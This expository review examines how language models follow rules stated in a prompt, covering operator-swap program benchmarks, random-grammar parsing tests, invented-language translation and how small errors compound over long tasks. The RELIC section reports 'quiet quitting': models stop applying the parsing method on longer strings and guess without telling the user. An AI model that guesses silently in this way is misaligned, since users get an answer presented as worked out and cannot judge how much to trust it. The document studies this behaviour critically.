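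On the human-written programs, the most common mistake among the three best models was a false success, where the model predicts that a faulty program will run. Each of these models gave 5,832 answers across all the conditions, including 509 to 779 false successes but only 63 to 169 answers that detected a fault and cited the wrong rule. By the published percentages, about three quarters of DS-Qwen 32B's errors on these programs occurred under the swap. That makes sense because Marinov and colleagues rewrote the programs to suit the new meanings. A division by zero then appears as `3045 * 0`, so a model that still treats `*` as multiplication would miss the fault.

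The three models made a wider mix of errors on fuzzed programs. False successes remained common, but each model also cited the wrong rule 597 to 1,003 times and rejected valid programs 341 to 453 times.

Marinov and colleagues also looked for the shortest programs on which these models failed, and found two that were five lines long. One has a "continue" outside any loop. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B identified the program as invalid but cited the rule for "break". The other sets a variable to 0 and then uses it as the divisor in a remainder operation. DS-Qwen 32B correctly identified the error as division by zero in a remainder operation but cited rule 24, which concerns negative signs, instead of rule 23.

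DS-Qwen 32B's mistake is a weak example of relying on habit, because the model correctly identified what was wrong with the program but gave the wrong number. Marinov and colleagues count it as an error because the task asks for the number, but a tester should separate such slips from false successes, where the model gets the program's behaviour wrong.

### Changing the rules or changing the programs

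Both studies found that models did much worse on fuzzed programs than on human-written ones, but the fuzzed programs are also much longer, so their unusual structure may not be the cause. In PrEx, the shortest fuzzed program has 85 lines and the longest human-written one has 80, so a tester can't compare programs of the same length.

Swapping the operators' meanings leaves a program's length, nesting and variables unchanged, so length can't fully explain why a model handles the usual meanings but fails under the swap. DS-Qwen 32B's fall from 93 to 21 percent on the same short programs is therefore much better evidence of reliance on habit than any model's fall between program sets.

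The comparison is imperfect because the swap can change how much of a program runs even if its text stays the same, as in the loop that never started. But skipping a loop should make a program easier to execute, so it is unlikely to explain lower scores. Symbol replacement is a less controlled comparison because it also lengthens the programs, from a median of 81 tokens to 142 for the human-written ones.

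Swapping meanings can also lower scores more when programs are larger. With the K rules, the swap lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 3 points on human-written programs, 9 on translated ones and 43 on fuzzed ones. Gemini could evidently apply the new meanings, since it did so almost perfectly on short programs. The translated and fuzzed programs run for about as many steps, so the extra code in the fuzzed ones is a likelier cause of the larger drop than running time.

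Using regression, Thimmaiah and colleagues also found that wrong answers on human-written programs were associated mainly with how deeply the execution entered nested loops, and wrong answers on fuzzed programs mostly with how many assignments the program carried out. These features tend to increase together, so the regression can only partly separate their effects.

### Which change does more harm?

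The two studies differ on whether the swap or the symbol replacement is harder. In Thimmaiah and colleagues' results on human-written programs, the swap lowered the final-value score more than the replacement did in 29 of 30 comparisons. Each comparison covers one model with one set of rules, either with or without written reasoning. In PrEx, the replacement lowered scores more in 26 of 32 similar comparisons. Marinov and colleagues report median drops of 19 points for the swap and 32 for the replacement.

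Much of this follows from what the tasks require. To get the final values right, a model has to apply almost every operator correctly, and most programs contain several that the swap affects. In PrEx, the swap directly affects only one of the five errors, division by zero. "Break", "continue" and the remainder operator keep their meanings, and a model can find an undeclared variable without knowing what + does. A model that missed every division by zero under the swap but got everything else right would score 83 percent. The three best models scored between 71 and 81 percent, so missed divisions by zero could account for most of their losses.

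Replacement affects more of the task because it disguises the symbols or keywords involved in four of the five errors. The results by error type fit this explanation. Models got worse at finding division by zero under the swap, and they had the most trouble with misplaced "break" and "continue" statements under the replacement.

The choice of models also contributes. In PrEx, models that answered without written reasoning had a median drop of 14 points under the swap and about 40 under the replacement. With written reasoning, the median drops were 20 and about 24, so most of the gap disappears. But two models that took part in both studies show that this can't be the whole story. These are their percentages on human-written programs with the K rules:

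| Model | Task | Usual meanings | Operator swap | Symbol replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Qwen 32B | Final values | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| DS-Qwen 32B | PrEx | 99 | 77 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning step by step | Final values | 77 | 8 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning step by step | PrEx | 99 | 81 | 72 |

DS-Qwen 32B did worse with the swap than with the replacement in both tasks. Qwen2.5 32B did worse with the swap when it had to give final values but worse with the replacement in PrEx, so which change is harder can depend on the task, even for the same model.

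The third difference is how the symbols are tokenized. Tokenizers often split the Caucasian Albanian letters in PLSemanticsBench into several pieces, while Marinov and colleagues chose symbols for PrEx that each take a single token. If splitting were the main problem, replacing the symbols should have hurt performance less in PrEx, but it hurt performance more.

Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested this by giving GPT-4o-mini the final-value task again with replacement symbols that its tokenizer keeps whole. Keeping the symbols whole didn't help. With the small-step rules, accuracy fell from 8.4 to 7.0 percent without written reasoning and from 21.8 to 19.3 percent with it. Results with the K rules were similar.

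The ablation covers only one model, and the scores without written reasoning were already too low to fall much further. Its baseline is also hard to reconcile with the main experiment. With written reasoning, the K rules and the original symbols, GPT-4o-mini scored 18.1 percent in the ablation but 38 percent in what appears to be the same condition of the main experiment. That gap is much larger than any effect of the symbols in the ablation. Still, nothing in either study suggests that tokenisation caused the disagreement between them, and the difference between the tasks explains most of it.

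### Models from 2026

The strongest models in PLSemanticsBench are from 2025. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) ran a related test on much newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5.5. They designed two small languages and put the rules in the prompt. The first is a form of symbol replacement, using unfamiliar symbols with ordinary meanings, such as a square for addition and a triangle for multiplication. The second uses the same symbols and also inverts the conditions, so "while_in" repeats the loop as long as its condition is false, and "if_in" runs its first branch when its condition is false.

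Wang and colleagues used 100 pairs of programs in each language. They rewrote the control flow of the second set without changing what the programs did. A typical pair has about 42 statements in total, so each program is about as long as the human-written ones in PLSemanticsBench. The model ran both programs on the same input and had to get both outputs right. Wang and colleagues also scored how well the rules the model reported using matched those in a reference execution, ignoring order.

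| Model | Outputs, new symbols | Outputs, inverted conditions too | Rule match, new symbols | Rule match, inverted conditions too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Opus 5.5 | 96 | 93 | 100 | 77 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96 | 91 | 98 | 70 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 83 | 73 | 95 | 87 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72 | 55 | 94 | 59 |

A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both programs right, so these figures understate accuracy on single programs. If errors were independent, GLM-5.3's 55 percent would correspond to about 74 percent per program, and Opus 5.5's 93 percent to about 96 percent.

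These results suggest that unfamiliar symbols are no longer much of an obstacle for the best models, or even for some small ones. Qwen3.8-27B got 96 percent of pairs right, while the somewhat larger Qwen2.5 32B, from 2024, got 56 percent of single programs right under symbol replacement in PLSemanticsBench. The comparison is rough because the programs and prompts differ. Wang and colleagues also didn't run the programs with ordinary symbols, so their results don't show how many of GLM-5.3's errors came from the new notation.

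Inverting the conditions lowered every model's score by 1 to 17 points. This is a milder conflict than the operator swap, because the new names "while_in" and "if_in" show that something has changed, whereas a swapped + looks like an ordinary one. GPT-6.1-Sol's 99 percent therefore doesn't show that it would do as well under a full swap, or on programs hundreds of lines long. Opus 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B lost only 3 and 5 points on outputs but more than 20 on the rules they reported, so, like Gemini 2.5 Pro, they could often run a program correctly without accurately reporting the rules.

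In their main test, which was harder, Wang and colleagues asked the models to prove, using supplied proof rules, that the two programs in each pair behave the same on every allowed input. Software checked the proofs. GPT-6.1-Sol's first attempt passed for 94 percent of pairs in both languages. Qwen3.8-27B's passed for only 39 and 41 percent, despite its high scores for running the programs. This was partly due to formatting, since 76 of its 200 first attempts were malformed, as were 58 of Opus 5.5's. Feedback from the checker raised Opus 5.5's pass rate from 54.5 to 97.5 percent, which suggests that its early failures came more from errors in writing the proofs than from misunderstanding the programs.

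## Models given invented grammars and languages

The altered programs in PLSemanticsBench still look like C, apart from some unfamiliar symbols. A tester can make the task less familiar by using software to generate a new grammar for the test as well as the inputs, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

A model is also very unlikely to have met the same grammar by chance. Take only grammars in Chomsky normal form, where each production turns a symbol either into two symbols that still need rewriting or into a single final symbol. With n symbols to rewrite (besides the start symbol) and t final symbols, there are at least

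2^(n³ + nt - 2n)

different grammars. With five of each, that is 2^140, or about 10^42.

Even when the grammar is invented, most models have probably trained on textbooks that explain how to check a string against any context-free grammar. Success therefore doesn't show that a model can work out a method for itself, but rule competence only requires it to apply one correctly.

### Two hundred random grammars

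Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, tested eight models from 2025 this way. The prompt contained a grammar and a string, and the model had to say whether the grammar could produce the string. Here is a small part of one grammar, slightly simplified:

```
S   → NT5 NT2
NT5 → NT0 NT5 | t23
NT0 → t24 | t30
NT2 → t4
```

This grammar produces the string t30 t24 t24 t23 t4. S becomes NT5 NT2, and NT2 becomes the final t4. NT5 becomes NT0 NT5 three times, which adds t30, t24 and t24, and then becomes t23. GPT-4.1-mini found this derivation by trying the different places to split the string in two.

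The generator has four settings: the number of nonterminal symbols, the number of terminal symbols, and the number of productions of each of two kinds. It picks productions at random and removes any that can't contribute to a finished string. Petty and colleagues generated about 1,000 grammars with every setting below 500. They kept the set of 200 across which the four numbers were least correlated, which makes their effects easier to separate.

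For each grammar, the researchers aimed for ten valid and ten invalid strings of every length from 1 to 50. They generated the valid strings from the grammar, choosing among each symbol's possible expansions with equal probability. They made the invalid strings by drawing terminal symbols at random and discarding any string that a parser accepted.

The table gives accuracy with valid and invalid strings weighted equally, so guessing scores 50 percent:

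| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| o3 | 70 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 63 |
| o4-mini | 59 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 49 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48 |

The last three models ran with a limit of 4,096 tokens or fewer, which may have cut off some of their answers.

Some models did well on small grammars and short strings. But as the number of two-symbol productions approached 500, every model fell to chance or below. Accuracy also fell quickly with string length, starting between 5 and 15 symbols depending on the model. GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini accepted almost every 50-symbol string, while GPT-4.1 rejected most strings of any length.

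### Less reasoning on harder problems

The standard way to check a string is to work up from short stretches to long ones. For each stretch, a parser tries every place to split it in two and every production that could join the parts. A string of ℓ symbols has (ℓ³ - ℓ)/6 combinations of stretch and split, which is 165 for ten symbols and 20,825 for fifty. With 500 productions, a fifty-symbol string could take 10.4 million checks.

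Petty and colleagues cite theoretical results on how many steps a Transformer may need when it writes out its reasoning. These results put the worst case between G × ℓ^1.7 and G × ℓ^6 steps, up to a constant, where G is the number of productions in the grammar and ℓ is the length of the string. By the lower figure, a string of fifty symbols should take about 15 times as many steps as a string of ten.

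The number of reasoning tokens rose more slowly than the length of the string, peaked at about a tenth of what the models could have used, and then fell.

To find out what had changed, Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. GPT-5 counted an answer as rule-based if it gave a full derivation or a rigorous argument that none existed, and as heuristic if it relied on clues such as the string's length. The share of rule-based answers peaked on short strings and then dropped quickly, at about the same lengths as token use did. GPT-5's labels matched the majority label from human raters on 83 percent of 62 sampled answers.

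Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting", because the model stops applying the method and guesses without telling the user. Some guesses are right. The DeepSeek model correctly rejected one string, but on the grounds that the string lacked t27, a symbol that wasn't in the grammar.

For o3 and o4-mini, quiet quitting is only an inference, because OpenAI reveals just the length of their reasoning. Petty and colleagues argue that these models must be guessing too, since the task requires more work as it grows. But the theoretical figures describe the worst case, and the random invalid strings may be far from it. If no valid string can begin with t75, a model needs to read only the first symbol to reject a string that begins with it. Longer random strings contain more obvious errors, so a model might legitimately reject them with less work.

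The mix of valid and invalid strings could also lower the average token count. Some grammars can't produce ten valid strings of every length, so at some lengths most of the test strings are invalid. Suppose a model always uses 4,000 tokens on a valid string and 2,000 on an invalid one. If half the strings at one length are valid and a quarter at another, its average falls from 3,000 to 2,500 tokens even though its method hasn't changed.

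Neither objection explains the fall in accuracy to chance or the heuristic reasoning that GPT-5 found in the GPT-4.1 models' answers. Quiet quitting is therefore well supported for those three models and plausible for o3 and o4-mini. A better test of o3 and o4-mini, whose reasoning is hidden, would count tokens on valid strings alone or use invalid strings one edit away from valid, which Petty and colleagues' software can produce but their experiments didn't use.

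Models may also have to give up on the largest problems. Petty and colleagues suggest that the models could succeed with better strategies. A careful solver can skip many of the 10.4 million checks, because most pairs of symbols won't combine in a sparse grammar. But if even a tenth were necessary, writing them out would take over a million tokens. The model's answer could still state that the work was unfinished.

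### Is there a cliff in the Chomsky hierarchy?

RELIC uses only context-free grammars, which are one level of the Chomsky hierarchy. The hierarchy ranks languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them. Regular languages need a fixed amount. Context-free languages need a stack, a memory in which the machine can reach only the most recent item. An example is any number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Adding an equal number of c's makes the language context-sensitive, so the machine may need to read and rewrite anywhere in a memory as long as the input. Recursively enumerable languages are at the top and can require unlimited memory.

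Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested 12 models on 115 tasks from all these levels. About 15 percent of the tasks came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote the rest by hand, though software can vary their size. Some tasks involve recognising strings and others producing them. Many also require details of how a machine reaches its result, such as the number of steps and the final state. An answer counts only if every part is correct.

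The table shows, for some of the models, the percentage of tasks each got right. It splits the context-free tasks by whether the machine ever has a choice of moves.

| Model | Regular | Context-free, no choice | Context-free, with choice | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33 | 21 | 29 | 25 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 7 | 19 | 21 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 29 | 14 | 9 |
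| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 21 | 24 | 7 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6 | 18 | 22 | 9 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, best of 32 tries | 14 | 46 | 65 | 44 | 30 |
| Average of all 12 models, one try | 22 | 13 | 16 | 10 | 11 |

Dong and colleagues' figures don't support the "performance cliff" they report between context-free and context-sensitive languages. The largest drop in the average is 9 points, between regular languages and the first group of context-free ones. The average drops only 5 points from the second context-free group to the context-sensitive tasks, and GPT-5 did better on the context-sensitive tasks than on either group of context-free ones.

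Claude Sonnet 4 had one of the clearest drops, from 24 to 7 percent, but those percentages appear to be 5 of 21 tasks and 2 of 28. Even if the two groups were equally hard for it, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. With 32 tries at each task, DeepSeek V3.1 solved 44 percent of the context-sensitive tasks at least once but only 14 percent of the regular ones, the opposite of what one would expect from the hierarchy.

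There is also little theoretical reason to expect performance to drop sharply from one level of the Chomsky hierarchy to the next. The hierarchy describes how much memory a machine needs as inputs grow without limit. Any language with a maximum string length is finite, and every finite language is regular, so the levels needn't match the difficulty of short tasks. A task's level here can also reflect the machine in the question rather than the language. In the example that Dong and colleagues print, the model has to run a context-sensitive machine on the string abba. The machine is meant to recognise even-length palindromes, which form a context-free language.

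That example is also faulty. Its list of moves gives two different moves for reading an a in one state, and none for reading two of the marks the machine writes. If the machine starts from the first letter, no sequence of the listed moves accepts abba, although the question describes abba as the kind of string the machine recognises. The checking program uses additional information to choose between moves, so a model that followed the printed list exactly could be marked wrong.

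One faulty example doesn't discredit the other 114 tasks. But Dong and colleagues checked the tasks by having two teams write the generators and the verifiers independently. That wouldn't necessarily catch a move missing from the prompt. With scores this low, it would be worth checking how many failures are due to faulty questions.

### Practising on the generator

A generator that can produce unlimited test questions can also produce unlimited training data. Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2025), in *Reasoning Core*, offered a collection of generators for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. One of the generators is a grammar that produces other grammars. In an expanded version of the paper, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) describe three kinds of task that use them:

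- decide whether a string has no derivation tree, exactly one, or several
- write out the tree
- list every symbol that could come next after the start of a string

For example, without brackets, 5-3-1 has two trees, one for each order of subtraction. A parser works out the correct answers.

Lacombe and colleagues released 10 million examples, about 5 billion tokens, for training models from the start. They tested this approach on two models with 56 and 68 million parameters, using half a billion tokens of ordinary text and up to as many tokens of generated data. The generated data raised the probability the models gave to correct answers on separate reasoning tests and slightly improved their predictions of ordinary text. However, the models that received it also had more training in total, which may explain some of the benefit. Lacombe and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may differ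 in larger models, and they ran no reinforcement-learning experiments.

They also write that the generated data is "immune to benchmark contamination". This is true in that each question is new, so a model can't have memorised its answer, but a model can still learn patterns in the generator's output, as BERT did with its logic puzzles. Lacombe and colleagues' software limits how often each answer appears, which stops a model from succeeding by always giving the most common one. But it can't remove every clue. For instance, longer strings have more places where a second tree could arise, so a model might learn to label long strings ambiguous.

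A high score after this kind of training could therefore mean that the model has learned to parse, or only that it has learned what this generator tends to produce. The score is still useful, because a model can learn a rule from examples, but the tester needs inputs from a different distribution to check whether it has. The *Reasoning Core* software has a setting for how bushy the derivation trees are, so researchers could train a model on bushy trees and test it on narrow ones with the same number of symbols. Testers usually won't know whether a commercial model's developer trained it on these or similar generators, which makes a second generator more important.

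Training on the task doesn't always raise the score. Petty and colleagues trained the two Gemma models on 100 of the RELIC grammars with the correct yes or no answers, and accuracy didn't change significantly. Both models were small, and answers alone may teach very little about how to parse. Partly for this reason, *Reasoning Core* includes worked steps with many of its examples.

### Languages that work against habit

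In September 2026, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They use "stochastic parrot", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, for the view that everything a model produces comes from surface patterns, such as which words tend to appear together. Zimmerman and colleagues described invented languages to models in plain English, with no examples of correct output. They designed the languages so that surface patterns would lead to wrong answers.

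The tests covered GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a version of Llama 3 without instruction training, and Qwen3 with and without written reasoning. Each of these five setups produced 50 outputs for every language, from up to three wordings of the prompt.

In one experiment, models received a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. In one condition, they were told to write an ordinary English story. In another, they were told to write a story in a new language built from those pairs. If models simply repeated what they had seen in the prompt, the two conditions should have produced similar text. With English commentary removed, rare pairs made up a median of 0.2 percent of GPT-4o's ordinary stories and 57 percent of its stories in the new language. Llama was the exception, with almost no rare pairs in either condition.

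In a second experiment, the models had to add an irrelevant verb after each main verb and mark it with the ending -qw. When the instructions emphasised that the second verb should be unrelated to the first, all five models produced verb pairs that were less similar.

Translation was the hardest test. In one task, -qw marks the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, while -jx marks the present in the first and the past in the second. A model that copies the endings will get the tenses wrong, much as a model that keeps the usual meaning of + fails an operator swap. A second translation task combined about 17 requirements, and its correct answer used digits and punctuation that didn't appear in the prompt. Qwen3 with written reasoning had a median similarity to the answer of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen3 occasionally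 produced an exact match.

Zimmerman and colleagues argue that even one such success is enough to refute the stochastic parrot view, because the correct translation is so improbable as a continuation of ordinary text that nobody could expect to produce it by chance. To rule out memorization, they searched eight large training collections for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts. The best explanation for an exact match is then that the model used the content of the instructions.

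That argument is sound for the exact translations, but the other results support it less directly. A model could fill a story with rare letter pairs by stringing together items from the list, which would show that it distinguished the two requests but not that it followed a grammar. Zimmerman and colleagues also count a translation as evidence when it is closer to the answer than a random string, and on the first translation task a model could achieve this partly by copying from the prompt. They also disclose that a copying error left the English-story condition with two prompt wordings instead of three, which is unlikely to matter much.

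Refuting the stochastic parrot view also doesn't show that a model has learned the rules, since there are many possibilities in between. One is the left-to-right heuristic for bracketed sums, which is wrong but is still a general procedure. It uses the meanings of the signs rather than which symbols occur together, and it applies to expressions nobody has written.

### Sometimes and every time

RELIC and the constructed-language study are compatible because they test different claims. An exact translation shows that a model can follow a new rule, and a wrong answer to a valid input shows that it doesn't always do so. Most models probably follow new rules some of the time.

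It can be easy to show that a model is able to produce an exact translation, even if it rarely does. A model that translates exactly 2 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of doing so at least once in 50 attempts. The 50 attempts also used the same passage, so even 50 perfect translations would be evidence about only one input.

The type of answer also affects what a test can show. One correct yes in RELIC does not show that a model can parse, since a guess would be right half the time. An exact translation or a complete derivation tree is almost impossible to guess. A tester should therefore ask for a long answer to show that a model can follow a new rule at all, and use many different inputs to measure how reliably it does so.

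In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) generated grammars that each define a pair of languages. Each production has a version for each language, so every sentence has exactly one translation, apart from some variation in verb endings. The researchers gave GPT-5 a grammar and a sentence to translate, with no sample translations. Its translations were nearly perfect for the shortest sentences and the smallest grammars, which had as few as 25 productions. Accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards 10,000 productions, and less steeply as the sentences grew from 3 words to 50.

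Fewer than 1 percent of the world's languages use object-verb-subject order, but GPT-5 translated into it from subject-verb-object order, as in English, about as well as into more common orders. The alphabet mattered much more than word order. GPT-5 did best with Latin letters, worse with Cyrillic and worse still with Hebrew. When the Hebrew words included vowel marks, it got no sentence exactly right at any length or grammar size.

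The scoring method might partly explain a score of zero even on three-word sentences. Computers can store some marked Hebrew letters in more than one way, and an exact comparison treats these versions as different unless software first converts them to a standard form. This problem doesn't affect the contrast between word order and plain Hebrew. GPT-5 could apply an unusual word-order rule but was less reliable at reproducing unfamiliar strings of letters. Its most common mistakes were choosing the wrong word from the right language, leaving a word untranslated and omitting a word.

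All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. *RELIC* predates GPT-5, so its scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) tests models including GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, on tasks with sequences of symbols such as matched brackets. The main experiments turned reasoning off, and accuracy was near zero on the bracket and binary-addition problems with the longest answers. People would normally let models write out steps for such problems, which these experiments didn't allow.

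Newer models probably do much better on invented grammars when they use reasoning, since GPT-6.1-Sol made almost no mistakes with short programs in two invented languages. But success on short programs doesn't show that a model given a grammar with 500 productions can reliably find the few that matter for each part of a string.

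## Whether a failure means a missing rule or a slip in applying it

Any wrong answer to a valid input counts against rule competence, but the cause matters for predicting and preventing further failures. A model that ignores brackets will keep failing where a bracket follows a minus sign, however much time it has. If a model instead loses its place in long expressions, it may succeed by working through them in pieces.

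### Three explanations for the same errors

One explanation, which could explain the successes as well as the failures, is that the model has only heuristics. A model with enough heuristics, each covering some common cases, can score very well on ordinary tests and then collapse when the distribution or the meanings change, as BERT did on the logic puzzles and Llama 3.3 70B did under the operator swap.

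A model may fail even though it has the rule, because it runs out of accuracy, context or effort. Models can often state a rule, apply it correctly many times and then make one mistake. Similarly, a calculator with a failing battery can give wrong sums even though it was designed to add correctly. On this view, a low score on long inputs measures how long the model can keep applying the rule accurately.

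A third possibility is that the distinction between a missing rule and a slip in applying it is false, because a neural network need not store a rule in one place and apply it in another. It might add two numbers by combining many partial patterns, and the result might be exact for some inputs, usually right for others and unreliable for the rest. This would explain why QwQ 32B could usually follow the swapped meanings with one style of rules but not with the other. There would then be no yes-or-no answer to whether a model has the rule, but researchers could still determine on which inputs it follows the rule.

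### How small errors add up

If a model applies each rule correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes T steps without a mistake with probability p^T. At 99 percent accuracy per step, the probability is 82 percent for 20 steps and 15 percent for 190. So a model can score low on long programs even if it applies each rule very reliably.

The three program sets in PLSemanticsBench show how far this calculation goes. GPT-5-mini's scores here are for the K rules with their usual meanings:

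| Programs | Median steps | Success at 99% per step | GPT-5-mini's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 20 | 82% | 99% |
| Model-translated | 180 | 16% | 96% |
| Fuzzer-generated | 190 | 15% | 51% |

If every program ran for the median number of steps, GPT-5-mini's score of 96 percent on the translated programs would mean about one error in 4,400 steps. At that rate, it should also get about 96 percent of the fuzzed programs right. It got 51 percent, which would mean about one error in 280 steps, a rate sixteen times as high.

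The median doesn't show how long the longest programs are, but those programs are unlikely to account for the gap. Half of the fuzzed programs run for 190 steps or fewer, and at one error in 4,400 steps GPT-5-mini would get nearly 96 percent of that half right. To score 51 percent overall, it would have to fail on almost all the other programs, and at that error rate they would need to average more than 12,000 steps.

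Something besides the step count must therefore make the fuzzed programs harder. They are far longer than the translated ones, with more decision points and values that depend more heavily on earlier assignments. The median fuzzed program also executes 86 assignments, compared with 62 for the median translated program, and reaches two levels of nested if-else statements rather than one. Any of these differences could raise the error rate per step, for instance by making the model find the next relevant line among hundreds. But a model that had never properly learned to handle deep nesting could produce the same scores.

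Longer executions do seem to make errors more likely within the fuzzed set. In the regression by Thimmaiah and colleagues, going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of execution length lowered GPT-5-mini's odds of a correct answer by 30 percent. The same percentile change in the number of lines lowered them by 22 percent.

### When errors are not independent

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the compounding formula to give the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s:

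H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50 percent, this gives a task length of 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9 percent. An improvement that hardly shows on short tasks can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long.

A further experiment tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers from -99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it had nothing to plan. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But Qwen3 32B, the best of this group, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs when it answered without written reasoning.

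Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. When the history was entirely correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

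A model that can look up and add a number on turn 1 still has the rule on turn 50, so these results suggest that the later failures are slips in applying it. They also show that slips can have a systematic cause.

Errors also cluster in practical work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that models working as agents on software tasks took a wrong step 3.0 percent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 percent of the time after a wrong one. Hard tasks would produce some clustering even if errors didn't cause further errors, so Sinha and colleagues' altered histories are better evidence that they do.

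If a test fails a model at its first mistake, self-conditioning can't lower the score, because it only begins after that mistake. The score depends on how often the model makes a mistake when it has made none so far. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8 percent of short agent tasks. If that rate simply compounded, the model would complete 33 percent of tasks four times as long, but it completed 22.2 percent. The average for all ten models, however, fell only from 76.3 to 50.5 percent, while the same calculation on the average gives about 34 percent. Longer tasks are evidently not just short ones repeated, and agents can sometimes recover from a mistake.

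In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) removed all of the history. One of their puzzles, Checkers Jumping, has two blocks of n pieces that must change places along a line by sliding and jumping, which takes (n+1)² - 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé put the winning strategy in the prompt and asked for each move separately, showing the model only the current position. The models made almost no errors at most positions, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time at a few positions in the larger puzzles. The difficult positions were largely different for different models.

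Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts doesn't fix such errors. Suppose a model gives the correct move 40 percent of the time at one position and the same wrong move otherwise. The majority of eleven attempts will be right only 25 percent of the time. If the model were right 92 percent of the time, a majority of eleven would fail about once in 12,000 votes. Asking for the next eight moves instead of one helped at the hardest positions. By combining this with voting, Pushkin and Abbé got o4-mini to solve puzzles with 13 pieces a side, which take 195 moves. When asked for single moves, it had failed on puzzles with more than 11 pieces a side.

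An error that recurs at the same position, even when the prompt is short and the strategy is supplied, is hard to call a slip. But if the model corrects the error by looking further ahead, it isn't simply missing the rule either. This pattern is some of the best behavioural evidence that models' failures mix missing rules with slips in applying them.

Recent models still do worse on longer sequences in some tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (October 2026) tests them on code for 3D scenes in which one event triggers the next. GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell least when the model worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. These tasks require design as well as execution, so the decline can't be attributed to failures in rule-following alone.

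### Controls that separate the explanations

A tester can change one condition at a time and see which explanation fits:

| Control | If the rule is missing | If the model slips |
|---|---|---|
| Same length, different structure | Fails on structures that the heuristic mishandles | Scores about the same |
| Same program, changed rules | Keeps giving the old answers | Scores about the same |
| More reasoning | Repeats the error | Makes fewer errors |
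| Code interpreter | Writes a program with the same error | Writes a correct program |
| Wrong answers | Match what a named heuristic gives | Scatter |

Real results are rarely as clear as those in the table. On expressions with ten digits and nine operations, a model that slips on 1 percent of operations scores about 91 percent, whether the expressions nest only to the left or in every possible way. The left-to-right heuristic gets all the left-nested expressions right and most of the others wrong. But nesting to the right may also cause more slips, because a model that works from left to right has to keep track of more unfinished operations. Comparing (5-(3-1)) with (5+(3-1)) avoids this problem, because the two have the same length and nesting, but the heuristic fails only on the first, where a minus comes before the inner parentheses.

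The operator swap keeps a program's length fixed, but a model that fails it may still have learned the new rules. It may just fail to keep suppressing the operators' familiar meanings. If each override carries a small risk of error, that would explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the swap on short programs but not on the fuzzed ones.

Larger reasoning budgets have produced some of the clearest contrasts in performance. In Sinha and colleagues' task, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add four numbers in one turn without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, the version trained to reason in writing, could add more than 100. GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80 percent accuracy. But written reasoning did not help Llama 3.3 70B under the operator swap. A larger budget is a fair test only if the model uses it, and the models in RELIC reasoned less as the strings got longer.

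A related control is to give the model the solution method in the prompt. Pushkin and Abbé point out that when Shojaee and colleagues did this for their puzzles, the models did little better. Not knowing the method therefore can't have been the main problem. Pushkin and Abbé also cite Lawsen, who reported in a reply that the same models could write a Python function that produced the complete solution.

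A correct program is good evidence that a model can express the rule, but the tester has to choose the rule carefully. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could reproduce the program from memory. Python already evaluates brackets correctly, so a model could pass the bracket test by giving Python the expression. If the operators were swapped, neither shortcut would work, because the model would have to write their new meanings into its program. Even then, the model would be relying on the interpreter to run the program, so success wouldn't show that it can follow the rule unaided.

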